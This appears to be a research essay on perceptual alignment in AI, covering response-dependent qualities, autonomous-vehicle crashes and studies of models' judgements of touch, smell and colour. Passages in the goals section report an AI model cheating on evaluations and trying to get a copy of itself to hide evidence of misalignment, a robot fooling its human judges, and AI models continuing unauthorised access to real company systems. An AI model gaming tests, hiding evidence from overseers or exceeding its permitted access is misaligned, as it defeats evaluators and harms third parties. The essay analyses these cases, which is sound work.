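A scientist with a complete physical description, including enough detail about the wearers' nerves and brains, might predict the itch without asking anyone, but that description would still include data about people. The need for such data is also easier to meet than it sounds, since a model that has read enough complaints about scratchy collars already has it.

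The pattern can't replace that data. Byrne and Hilbert discuss the claim that green is the disposition to look green. They see nothing wrong with it as a claim about what green is, but they say it would be useless for explaining green to someone with no idea what green is, since it uses the word. Similarly, a developer who told an AI only that itchy things are things that make people itch would give it the standard for a right answer without any information about which things meet that standard.

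### Accuracy about people

One can accept all of this and still call it a matter of accuracy. If being itchy is a power to make wearers itch, then "this sweater is itchy" is an ordinary claim about a sweater and its wearers, and it is true or false whatever the assistant says.

This reply seems correct. When people make mistakes about photographs, an assistant can agree with them and be wrong, but for itchiness, agreement and accuracy are nearly the same. An assistant whose judgements match the responses of suitable wearers in suitable conditions is also right about which sweaters are itchy. Some people conclude that perceptual alignment is only a matter of capability, but whether that follows is a separate question.

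Everyone might be wrong about how much heat a sweater holds in, but perhaps not about whether it itches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes the philosopher Crispin Wright's account, on which a suitable subject's judgements determine the facts about secondary qualities. If itchiness fits that account, suitable wearers can't all be wrong about it. This affects what a developer should do when a model disagrees with a panel of careful raters. If they disagree about heat, she can send the sweater to a laboratory and may find that the raters were wrong. If they disagree about itching, she can check whether the raters were suitable and the conditions fair, but if they were, she has to conclude that the model is wrong.

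The argument also doesn't cover goals or instructions. It separates perceptual alignment from sensing objects well, but leaves open whether perceptual alignment is separate from value alignment.

### Where people are the wrong standard

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look clearly different in length because the arrowheads at their ends point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Length isn't a response-dependent quality, so the lines are equal however they look. A robot carpenter that shared the illusion would cut wood to the wrong size.

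A radiologist may see nothing unusual in a scan when a later biopsy finds cancer. The patient would want an AI to find the tumour, even if that meant disagreeing with the radiologist. People can't see infrared light, so when a thermal camera shows where heat is escaping from a house, there is no human visual judgement to disagree with.

Similar cases arise with smell. Eleven of the 40 participants in *Sniff AI* suggested safety uses, such as detecting explosives or doing the work of sniffer dogs, which airports use because dogs can smell things people can't.

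These cases pose a difficulty for Zhong and colleagues' definition of perceptual alignment, which requires only that an AI's assessments agree with people's judgements. Under this definition, a system that judges the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion to be unequal counts as better aligned than one that judges them correctly. It seems better to limit the aim to qualities for which human experience sets the standard than to accept this result and say that perceptual alignment is sometimes undesirable.

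But that limit can't be a list of objects or senses, because the same object can raise both kinds of question. Type designers usually make a capital O slightly taller than a capital H, because at equal heights the O looks smaller. An AI that designs typefaces needs to know both how tall the letters are and how tall they look. Similarly, natural gas has almost no smell, so suppliers add a compound that people can smell at very low concentrations. Choosing that compound depends on how sensitive human noses are, but building a good electronic leak detector does not.

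### Perceiving like people or modelling them

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people see one of two equal lines as longer. An AI that perceives as people do would also estimate their lengths as unequal. An AI that models how people perceive would judge the lines to be equal and separately predict that viewers will see one as longer. Either system could tell a graphic designer how the drawing will look, but only the second would be reliable for a carpenter who needs to know the real lengths.

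Zhong and colleagues' definition of perceptual alignment leaves open whether an "assessment" is a system's own verdict or its prediction of what people will say. The distinction makes little difference for itchiness. On the response-dependent view, to judge that a sweater is itchy is to judge that it would make suitable wearers itch, and an assistant can make that judgement without skin. But the distinction matters for length, because there the verdict and the prediction ought to differ. Modelling human responses is therefore enough for response-dependent qualities such as itchiness, and it is safer for everything else.

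Perceiving as people do could still help an AI with unfamiliar cases. Someone who puts on a sweater made from an unfamiliar fibre feels the itch without a theory of it. A model of human touch that developers fitted to 20 fabrics might fail on the twenty-first. A system that processed touch as people do would have a better chance with the new fabric, because it would respond to the same features that people respond to.

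A system also has to use its model of people at the right time. Suppose an AI with very sharp vision lays out a leaflet in pale grey type on white paper. It can read the type easily, and if someone asked, it could predict that older readers will struggle. But that ability doesn't improve the leaflet unless the AI uses it when choosing the colour. A system with ordinary human eyesight would have noticed the problem without being asked.

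A developer could combine the two approaches by building one component that perceives as people do, illusions included, and having the rest of the system use it when human impressions matter. The carpenter's measurements would come from elsewhere. If human-like vision performs worse, this design would also avoid reducing accuracy across the whole system. Perceptual alignment seems to require modelling human perception, and perceiving like people is one way to build the model.

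### Whose experience counts

So far "people" has meant a single audience with a single set of responses. Levine (1998), in *Physicalism and objective colour*, reports that the philosopher C. L. Hardin criticised the dispositional view of colour on this point, arguing that there is no principled way to say who counts as a normal observer or which conditions count as normal. A different choice of observer gives the object a different colour. Hardin concluded that only experiences are coloured.

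Johnston's less drastic answer is to drop the standard observer and speak of red for one kind of perceiver under one kind of condition, and red for another kind under another. He also allows a version that refers to standard perceivers "as they actually are". On that version, chillies would still be spicy even if everyone's tongue changed and chillies no longer burned. An assistant that recommends food would still need to notice the change, because its users would want to know how food tastes to them now.

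Pettit explains how speakers can sometimes settle a disagreement without choosing a standard observer. People who use a word such as "red" want to pick out the same objective feature. When they disagree about how something looks, they search for an influence to discount, such as bad lighting. They are right to discount it if doing so best helps them converge on a common feature.

This works well for the photograph of a dress that spread across the internet in February 2015. Some people saw the dress as blue and black, and others saw white and gold. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives poor clues to the lighting, so viewers make different allowances for it without realising. People who see the dress itself in good light largely agree that it is blue and black, which is a reason to discount the photograph and accept their answer.

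But Pettit's method doesn't answer the separate question of how the photograph looks. A shop that wanted to use the picture in an advertisement would need to know that its customers would disagree about what they saw. An AI that gave only the most common answer would do well on a simple measure of agreement but be wrong about how the picture looked to a large minority.

Colour-vision deficiency shows that the right standard depends on the task, even for the same person. About one man in twelve of northern European descent has some difficulty telling reds from greens. Pettit's method gives a reason to discount such a man's impression that a certain red matches a certain green, because other people can tell them apart. But an assistant drawing him a bus map has to take that impression into account, or he will confuse routes drawn in those two colours. When he asks whether a tie goes with a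 shirt, he may want to know what his colleagues will see. A system that only perceived like a typical viewer could help with the tie but would be little use for the map, while one that modelled both kinds of vision could help with both.

People differ in taste and smell too. Some find the chemical PTC intensely bitter, while others taste almost nothing, and the difference is largely inherited. Coriander leaves taste fresh to many people and soapy to others. In cases like these an average can be misleading. Here are invented ratings from four people who scored the bitterness of three drinks from 0 to 10:

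| Person | Kale juice | Coffee | Tonic water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Dev | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

An assistant that matched the averages exactly would rate coffee the most bitter of the three drinks and the other two equally bitter. But none of the four people finds coffee the most bitter, and each rates kale juice and tonic water eight points apart. The assistant's scores for those two drinks would be at least 3.5 points away from everyone's. If it instead treated Ana and Ben as one pair and Chloe and Dev as another, and used each pair's averages to predict that pair's ratings, it would be within half a point of every rating.

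*Sniff AI* included a comparison that could have this problem. The researchers asked six language models to describe each scent as an average person would, then compared the results with the average position of the human descriptions in an embedding model's space. If half the participants thought of baking and the other half of chewing gum, that average might resemble neither description. The participants came from 14 countries, and their accounts often drew on personal experience. One described sandalwood as "an expensive candle or home incense". Some of the variation may therefore have come from what people associated with a smell rather than from the smell itself, and the two are hard to separate using descriptions alone.

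Zhong and colleagues are more optimistic about touch. They argue that people broadly agree on how things feel and differ mainly in degree or emphasis, as when one person calls cement rough and another calls it very rough. They cite research that found strong agreement across languages on basic qualities such as roughness and hardness. Their own study is a narrower test, since its 40 participants were all between 18 and 39 and none had a sensory impairment that would affect how they handled the samples. No one in the smell study had an impaired sense of smell either. Differences of degree can also matter a great deal to someone buying clothes, since a person who finds a sweater slightly itchy may keep it, while a person who finds it very itchy will return it.

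## Telling a failure of perception from a failure of goals

When a customer returns an itchy sweater, the shop learns that its assistant made a bad suggestion but not why. The assistant may have misjudged how the wool feels, or it may have judged the wool correctly and suggested the sweater for the profit. To find out, the shop can correct the assistant's perception and its goals one at a time and see whether the bad suggestion goes away.

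The shop might start with the percept, meaning what the assistant takes the garment to be like. It gives the assistant the wearer's own verdict on each fabric, without changing the assistant's goal or the customer's request. If the assistant now suggests something comfortable, the failure was perceptual. Then the shop goes back to the original assistant and corrects only its goal, so that comfort comes ahead of profit. If the bad suggestion disappears, the goal was at fault. Rewording only the request can reveal a fault in following instructions.

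Sometimes either correction is enough. An assistant might slightly underestimate the itch and give slightly too much weight to profit, so that fixing either error makes it choose cotton. In other cases, both corrections are needed. An assistant that thinks scratchy wool is soft and also favours profit will keep suggesting the wool until the shop corrects both errors.

The second half of the test counts only when the new goal is closer to what people wanted in the first place, because almost any failure disappears if you change the goal enough. If the shop forbade its assistant to suggest knitwear, for example, the assistant would stop suggesting itchy sweaters, but that wouldn't show that it had been pursuing the wrong goal.

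Part of the test is easy to run in a laboratory. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) degraded street photographs with motion blur, darkness or a blank rectangle, each at three strengths. They asked vision-language models the same questions about the clean and degraded versions, including whether it was safe to drive forward. Because the questions stayed the same, they could attribute changes in the answers to the images. With degraded images, the models failed to mention pedestrians and traffic signs, mentioned objects that weren't there and judged safety inconsistently.

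This reverses the first half of the test by damaging a percept and looking for a failure. Some of the damage was also drastic. Cheng and Li measured it with a separate program that labels each part of a scene. The average overlap between its labels and the correct ones fell from 77% on clean images to 26% on the most heavily darkened ones. They also counted a non-committal answer about safety as a failure, although "I can't tell" is a sensible answer for a nearly black photograph.

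Perception and goals can each be sound or faulty, which gives four combinations. Here is a case of each:

| Perception | Goal | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | In a simulation, Uber's later driving software recognises a pedestrian and brakes in time |
| Faulty | Sound | A Cruise car registers a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side collision, and pulls over |
| Sound | Faulty | GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, reasons about the test it is taking and cheats |
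| Faulty | Faulty | Uber's 2018 software fails to recognise a pedestrian, and its rules hold back emergency braking |

The cases are less tidy than the table, and the one in the last row is the best documented.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classifications second by second:

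| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
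| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was walking across the road.

The software's priorities then made things worse. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second before braking whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. The delay was meant to give the human operator time to take over. If the strongest braking the software allowed still couldn't prevent the crash after that, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

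Correct perception alone would probably have prevented the crash. Uber simulated the same scene with software from September 2018, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber had also changed the braking rules, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of better perception. But stopping from 45 mph in the roughly 80 metres that remained takes a deceleration of only about 2.5 metres per second squared, and the old rule held back the brakes only when the car needed more than 7.

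Correcting the priorities alone would have helped less. When the software registered an emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres from its speed at that moment. Immediate full braking would therefore have made the collision much slower, but would have prevented it only if the brakes had responded almost instantly.

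The braking rule was part of a goal because it set how much unnecessary hard braking Uber would accept in exchange for fewer or milder collisions. Uber adopted the rule because it expected its software to detect hazards that weren't there. The faulty priority was partly a response to unreliable perception, which is one reason the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in practice.

The test compares parts of the software and does not assign blame for the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and that system avoided hitting the pedestrian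 in 17 of them.

Rane and colleagues attribute the crash to the car's not understanding that someone might cross a road without using a crosswalk. The NTSB report partly supports them, since the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. But according to the report, the software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian. The changing labels and discarded positions therefore seem at least as important as the missing concept. Uber later added the missing goal and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed.

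The software was simply inaccurate, because the woman was on foot however anyone perceived her. A human driver who was paying attention would probably have seen that, so the software did diverge from human perception. But engineers could have found and fixed the error using correctly labelled sensor recordings, without knowing how the street looked to people.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

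An analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, traced the second movement to a misreading of the impact (Cruise, 2024). The software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and registered a frontal collision as a side collision. As a result, the car began a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the location as a suitable place to stop.

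If the car had perceived the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop under the same rules, and the dragging wouldn't have happened. It's less clear that its goals needed correcting, because other road users would generally want a car to get out of the way after a glancing blow to the side.

A rule of staying put after any collision would also have prevented the dragging, even if the car still misperceived the collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. Better detection of the impact could produce that result, but so could a more cautious response to it. Exponent gave some support for caution when it concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver wouldn't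 need to know which part of the car had hit something. The case is still mainly a failure of perception, because Exponent identified the car's mistaken perception of a side collision as the root cause.

At the first impact, though, a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The Cruise car hit her about 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. According to Exponent, drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken more than another second. The software did worse than a human driver only after the impact, and even then its mistake was simple inaccuracy about a physical fact, the point of impact on the car.

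A more recent case shows that the same manoeuvre can come from different failures, so telling them apart depends on knowing what the car registered. In September 2025, a Waymo driverless car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from where the car was. If the car would have waited had it detected them, the failure was one of perception, and a person in the same position might have missed the lights too. If it would have driven on regardless, the fault lay in its priorities or its knowledge of the rules.

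### Cheating with a sound percept

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

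The model could hardly have cheated this way if it had badly misread its environment, and METR observed that it showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. More accurate perception probably would not have stopped the cheating, and might have revealed more opportunities for it. A model that perceived the same things but aimed to solve the tasks as intended would have had no reason to cheat. METR did not test either change, so this is an inference, but it points to a failure of goals.

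The main alternative explanation for the cheating is the instructions. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If stating the rules more plainly had stopped the cheating, the instructions or the model's handling of them would have been partly at fault. But OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A model that had only misunderstood the rules would have no obvious reason to hide what it had done.

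It also mattered whether the evaluators noticed the cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust, but the gap shows how badly evaluators could have overestimated the model if they had missed the cheating.

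In a well-known case from 2017, the human judges did miss what was happening. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. The judges approved because it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Giving the robot better perception wouldn't have helped, because its training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp to the judges. Their misperception gave the robot a faulty goal. The researchers instead improved the judges' perception by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to estimate. Closer agreement between human and machine perception wouldn't have prevented the failure either, because an AI monitor that saw the clips as the judges did would also have reported a successful grasp.

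### A borderline case

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models' instructions described the environment as simulated, with no internet access. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models involved mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation.

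If that account is right, the incidents began with a false belief, and the models were pursuing a goal that would have been legitimate in a real exercise. But this belief was a percept only in a loose sense, because it concerned whether a computer system was live, not how anything looked, sounded or felt. It also came from what people had told the models, and a human tester with the same briefing might have believed it too.

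What happened next resembles the first half of the test. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising the same about its own target. A correct belief was enough to stop only the research model, which suggests that Opus 4.7 gave too much weight to finishing the exercise. The models were working on different exercises, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the same initial mistake can hide a difference in goals.

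### The failure that would count most

In the Uber and Cruise cases, engineers could have used physical facts to correct what the system perceived. A failure that physical facts don't correct would be stronger evidence that perceptual alignment is a separate problem. In such a failure, people and the AI would state the same goal, and further preference training would not fix the error, but data about human perception would.

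Suppose the wearer and the assistant both say that the aim is a sweater she can wear all day without itching, but the assistant keeps suggesting scratchy ones. The shop trains it on thousands more customers' choices between pairs of suggestions, and it still suggests scratchy sweaters. Then the shop adds wearers' ratings of how different fabrics feel against the skin, without changing the assistant's goal, and the scratchy suggestions stop.

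Verbal agreement is the weakest of these conditions, because a system can state a goal it doesn't pursue. The shop would do better to add a direct check by telling the assistant which of its candidate sweaters the wearer finds itchy. If the assistant then avoids them, it was probably already aiming for her comfort.

Preference training has to be tested fairly. Preference data and perceptual data overlap, since someone who rejects a sweater because it itches also tells us a little about how wool feels. If a shop collected a few hundred choices and then a million ratings of itchiness, it would learn only that more data helps. A fairer comparison would use the same garments and the same amount of wearers' time for both kinds of data. Half the wearers would choose between pairs of garments, and the other half would rate each garment for warmth, softness and itch.

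The shop should also try training the assistant on laboratory measurements, such as the thickness and stiffness of the fibres. If those work as well as wearers' ratings, the failure was ordinary inaccuracy about cloth. And it should test every version on fabrics that were not in the new data, since an assistant could simply memorise the ratings. Here are invented results for three assistants, showing the percentage of suggestions that wearers found itchy:

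| Extra training | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Customers' choices between suggestions | 8 | 29 | 29 |
| Laboratory measurements of fabrics | 30 | 8 | 28 |
| Wearers' ratings of how fabrics feel | 29 | 8 | 8 |

Assistant A seems to have had the wrong goal, since learning more about fabrics made almost no difference to it. Assistant B was wrong about the cloth, and either source of information about fabrics corrected it. Assistant C needed to learn how people respond to fabrics, but it did not learn this from their choices or from measurements. Of the three, its failure would be the strongest evidence that aligning perception is a separate problem.

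Whether anyone has shown a failure like Assistant C's is a separate question. Behaviour alone may not identify the fault, because different combinations of percept and goal can lead to the same suggestions. A result like this would still be good evidence that perception can fail independently and can need its own remedy, though it would not show that perception has to come first.

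## What tests of current models show

Researchers have so far run simpler experiments than the shop's. They give a model a fabric, a scent, a colour or a picture, often only described in words, and compare its judgement with people's. The results give some idea of how large the mismatch is, which senses it affects, and whether more accurate models have less of it. These experiments can't identify a failure like Assistant C's, because the researchers don't change the model's goals or retrain it.

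### Touch

Zhong and colleagues set up their touch experiment in early 2024 as a guessing game. A participant felt two of the 20 fabrics inside a black box and said aloud how one, the target, differed from the other, the reference, for example that it was lighter but rougher. The system was given the identity of the reference and had to guess the target. If it guessed wrong, the fabric it had guessed became the new reference, and the participant described the difference again. The system had up to five guesses. Each of the 40 participants played twice, for 80 games in total.

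The guesser was text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers and, unlike a chatbot, can't reply. The researchers used it to convert a written description of each fabric in advance. During a game it converted the participant's words too, and the system combined the two:

prediction = reference + 2 × participant's words

Each term is a list of numbers, and the list for the participant's words is scaled to a standard length. The system guessed the fabric whose list was closest in direction to the prediction. After a wrong guess, it added the next description to the running total.

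The system identified the target in 18 of the 80 games, or 22.5%. Zhong and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at 23.7%, which is correct for five guesses among 19 fabrics if guesses can repeat. Without repeats, the rate would be 26.3%. The system therefore did no better than random guessing. But with only 80 games, its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15% to 33%, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage over chance. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because it places only 16 of the 18 successes within the five permitted guesses, and counting only those would lower the rate to 20%.

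The system identified silk satin 100% of the time, but each fabric was the target in only four games, which is too few to show that the model had learned what silk satin feels like. Five other fabrics scored two out of four, four scored one, and ten scored none, including denim, faux leather and faux fur. If the system had guessed at random, there would have been about a 6% chance of at least one of the 20 fabrics scoring four out of four. The system also guessed silk satin unusually often, which would raise its score on that fabric whether or not it could recognize it.

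The other main result is more encouraging, because it shows that the model did contain some information about touch, even though the system couldn't use it to win the game. After each wrong guess, the participant rated from 1 to 10 how similar the guessed fabric felt to the target. These ratings covered 137 of the 190 possible pairs. Their correlation with the similarities in the model's representation was 0.44, so the model's similarities accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. On average, 30% of the three fabrics most similar to a given fabric in the model's representation were also among the three that people rated most similar to it, compared with about 16% expected by chance.

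Some of the mismatch may come from the written descriptions. The two wool entries share three identical sentences, about sheep, greasiness and warmth, and the two cotton entries share two. A model that compares texts would place each pair close together regardless of what it had learned about touch. This weakens the finding that the model organised fabrics by type of fibre rather than by feel.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from a shortage of text about touch. They counted words in two collections that developers have often used for training, one of Wikipedia articles and one of novels. Colour words made up 0.15% of the words in the Wikipedia articles, and words from the fabrics' names made up 0.0033%, a ratio of about 45 to 1. In the novels, the ratio was about 22 to 1. A fabric's name doesn't describe how it feels, so the counts are only weak evidence about the cause.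 The experiment also doesn't show how well ChatGPT, the assistant in their sweater example, would have played the game.

### Smell

*Sniff AI* used much the same game with 20 essential oils and a larger model of the same kind, text-embedding-3-large. In the first task, the participant smelled a single scent and described it, and the system had three guesses. It succeeded in 22 of 80 rounds (27.5%). In the second task, the participant described how a target scent differed from a reference, as in the touch game, and the system had five guesses. It succeeded in 60 of 160 rounds (37.5%).

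The researchers don't give a chance rate for either task. Random guessing without repeats would succeed 15% of the time in the first task and about 26% in the second, so the system did clearly better than chance at both.

It did this with less help than the touch system had. The catalogue entry for rosemary listed the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number but did not describe the smell, so the model had to supply any link between "fresh and green" and rosemary. The touch system's entry for silk satin, by contrast, began with the description "luxuriously smooth, soft, glossy".

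But the system could sometimes have identified a scent without having learned much about smells. Participants often described a scent by where they had smelled it before. One said that lavender was like "a teddy bear sleep product", and the system guessed correctly. A model trained on text that links lavender with bedtime products could make that guess even if it had not learned that lavender smells more like rosemary than like vanilla. The higher score for smell may partly reflect what the system had learned about how people use scents.

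The results for individual scents were unstable:

| Scent | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 4 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| Peppermint | 2 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Oakmoss | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Black pepper | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Jasmine | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Rosemary | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

The model appeared to understand oakmoss but not jasmine in the first task, and jasmine but not oakmoss in the second. Some change is unsurprising because the tasks differed, but the table is a good reason not to read much into silk satin's score of four out of four. Rosemary is the most convincing failure, with no successes in 12 rounds.

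Peppermint scored high partly because the system guessed it so often. In the second task, the system guessed peppermint 137 times out of 648 (21%), when an even spread would have been 5%. Participants noticed that if they mentioned mint or citrus, the system tended to guess peppermint or lemon, even when they had said that the scent wasn't minty or citrusy. That looks like a failure to handle "not", which is a language-processing fault that a chatbot might well not share.

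Many participants also found smells hard to put into words, so some of the wrong guesses in both games may come from the descriptions rather than the model. Neither study reports how well a second person would have guessed from the same descriptions, so it is unclear how many. If people could identify only 40% of the scents from strangers' descriptions, the system's 37.5% would be close to human performance.

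Comparisons of vocabulary need similar caution. For their Japanese benchmark of *shitsukan*, the sensed quality of materials, Shiono and colleagues collected the terms that people used for objects in pictures. The models' terms overlapped only a little with these, but people who checked the models' terms found them natural. Many different words can describe a wooden bowl well, so a model that uses different words than people do hasn't necessarily misjudged it.

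### Learning about the senses from text

An earlier study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), had more favourable results. The researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. The models received everything as text, such as a colour's hex code. Their judgements correlated with people's in all six domains. The pattern of similarities also reproduced two structures familiar to psychologists, the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together although one is much higher.

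The models might have read some of the human results during training, since four of the six datasets came from earlier publications. But the researchers collected the data on pitch and consonants themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised those. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information one can extract from language alone.

Zhong and colleagues describe their result for touch as the exact opposite of this one. That seems too strong, because a significant correlation shows only that there is some match, and their correlation of 0.44 for fabrics was significant too. Identifying one fabric among 20 from a stranger's description is also much harder than rating how alike two things are.

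Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered far more words and compared the senses with one another. They used two existing sets of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, for about 4,442 words. Each word was rated on 18 features. Seven of these, such as how pleasant or how concrete the word's meaning is, didn't refer to a particular sense or action. Six concerned the senses and used questions like "How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?" The other five concerned actions with different parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

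People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers used that disagreement as the standard. For each feature, they calculated how well one person's ratings correlated with another's, then how well a model's correlated with a person's. The table gives the number of features on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
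|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or action (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the senses than on the first group. GPT-4 met the standard on four of the six senses, while the other three models failed on all six. A separate analysis compared whole patterns of similarity between words. For the two OpenAI models, the match was only slightly lower for the senses than for the first group, but much lower for actions. For the two Google models, the match was about equally poor for the senses and actions. The paper's title, which says that language models fail to recover sensory features, therefore fits some of the models better than others.

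The standard is also fairly lenient. Individual ratings are noisy, so an observer that always gives the typical answer will agree with each person more closely than two people agree with each other. This probably explains why GPT-4 agreed with individuals about touch and sight more than they agreed among themselves. The result shows that GPT-4 had a good idea of the average response, but gives little evidence of whether it could predict a particular person's.

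GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, had its greatest advantage over GPT-3.5, which hadn't learned from images, on features closely connected with sight. The strength of that connection explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage. It explained 26% in the comparison between Gemini, which had also learned from images, and PaLM, which hadn't. Touch features also improved, although neither GPT-4 nor Gemini had any touch data. That makes sense, because people tend to be able to handle the things they see. But the models in each pair differed in more than whether they had learned from images, and Xu and colleagues say they couldn't isolate the effect of visual training.

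The questions limit what one can conclude about perceptual alignment. A model can know that people experience flowers mainly by sight and smell without knowing what a rose smells like. It could score perfectly on this test and still not know which sweaters itch, which would matter if it were helping someone buy clothes. At least some of the prompts also asked how "human beings" rate a word, so in those cases the models were predicting people's responses rather than giving their own.

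### Structure inside the layers

Besides collecting a model's ratings, researchers can look inside the model if its developers have published its internal numbers. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces a new representation from the previous one. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) measured how well each layer's representation matched people's similarity judgements about colour, pitch, taste and emotion.

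Researchers tested small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For colour, they gave a model a short phrase that contained a hex code, then recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of the phrase. They repeated this for every colour and used the distances between the results at each layer to build a similarity matrix, which they compared with people's. They also used the distances to draw a map of the colours, and checked how closely it fit the human map after rotation.

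The match was usually weak in the early layers, strongest somewhere in the middle and weaker again towards the end. At its best layer, Llama-3-8B arranged the colours in a recognisable wheel. The match for emotion weakened less than the others in the later layers. Taste had the right overall layout, but the distances between individual tastes were unreliable. One model's colour structure faded, partly recovered and then faded again, and Singh and Chopra can't explain why.

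*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a similar peak for colour in the early and middle layers, measured against the LAB colour formula rather than new ratings from people. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "red" produced a closer match than figurative ones. The paper attributes the decline after the peak to language models being trained to predict words. Information about which colours look alike may help in earlier layers, but the last layers have to prepare to predict the next word.

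These results fill part of the gap that Kawakita and colleagues left because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's internal representations. They show that a language model can contain a colour wheel, at least among the smaller models that researchers can inspect. Despite the decline in the last layers, the model may still have the information and answer well, because the final representation might arrange colours by which word comes next and still support accurate similarity ratings. Checking this would require testing both the layers and the answers of the same model. Singh and Chopra also caution that a similar structure isn't evidence of human-like perception.

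### Choosing a colour for a word

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people and 162 models to match words like "banana" and "hope" to colours. They used the board from a party game, which has a grid of 480 colours. Each participant saw 15 of 100 words and chose the best colour for each. The researchers excluded the answers of nine people who reported a colour-vision deficiency.

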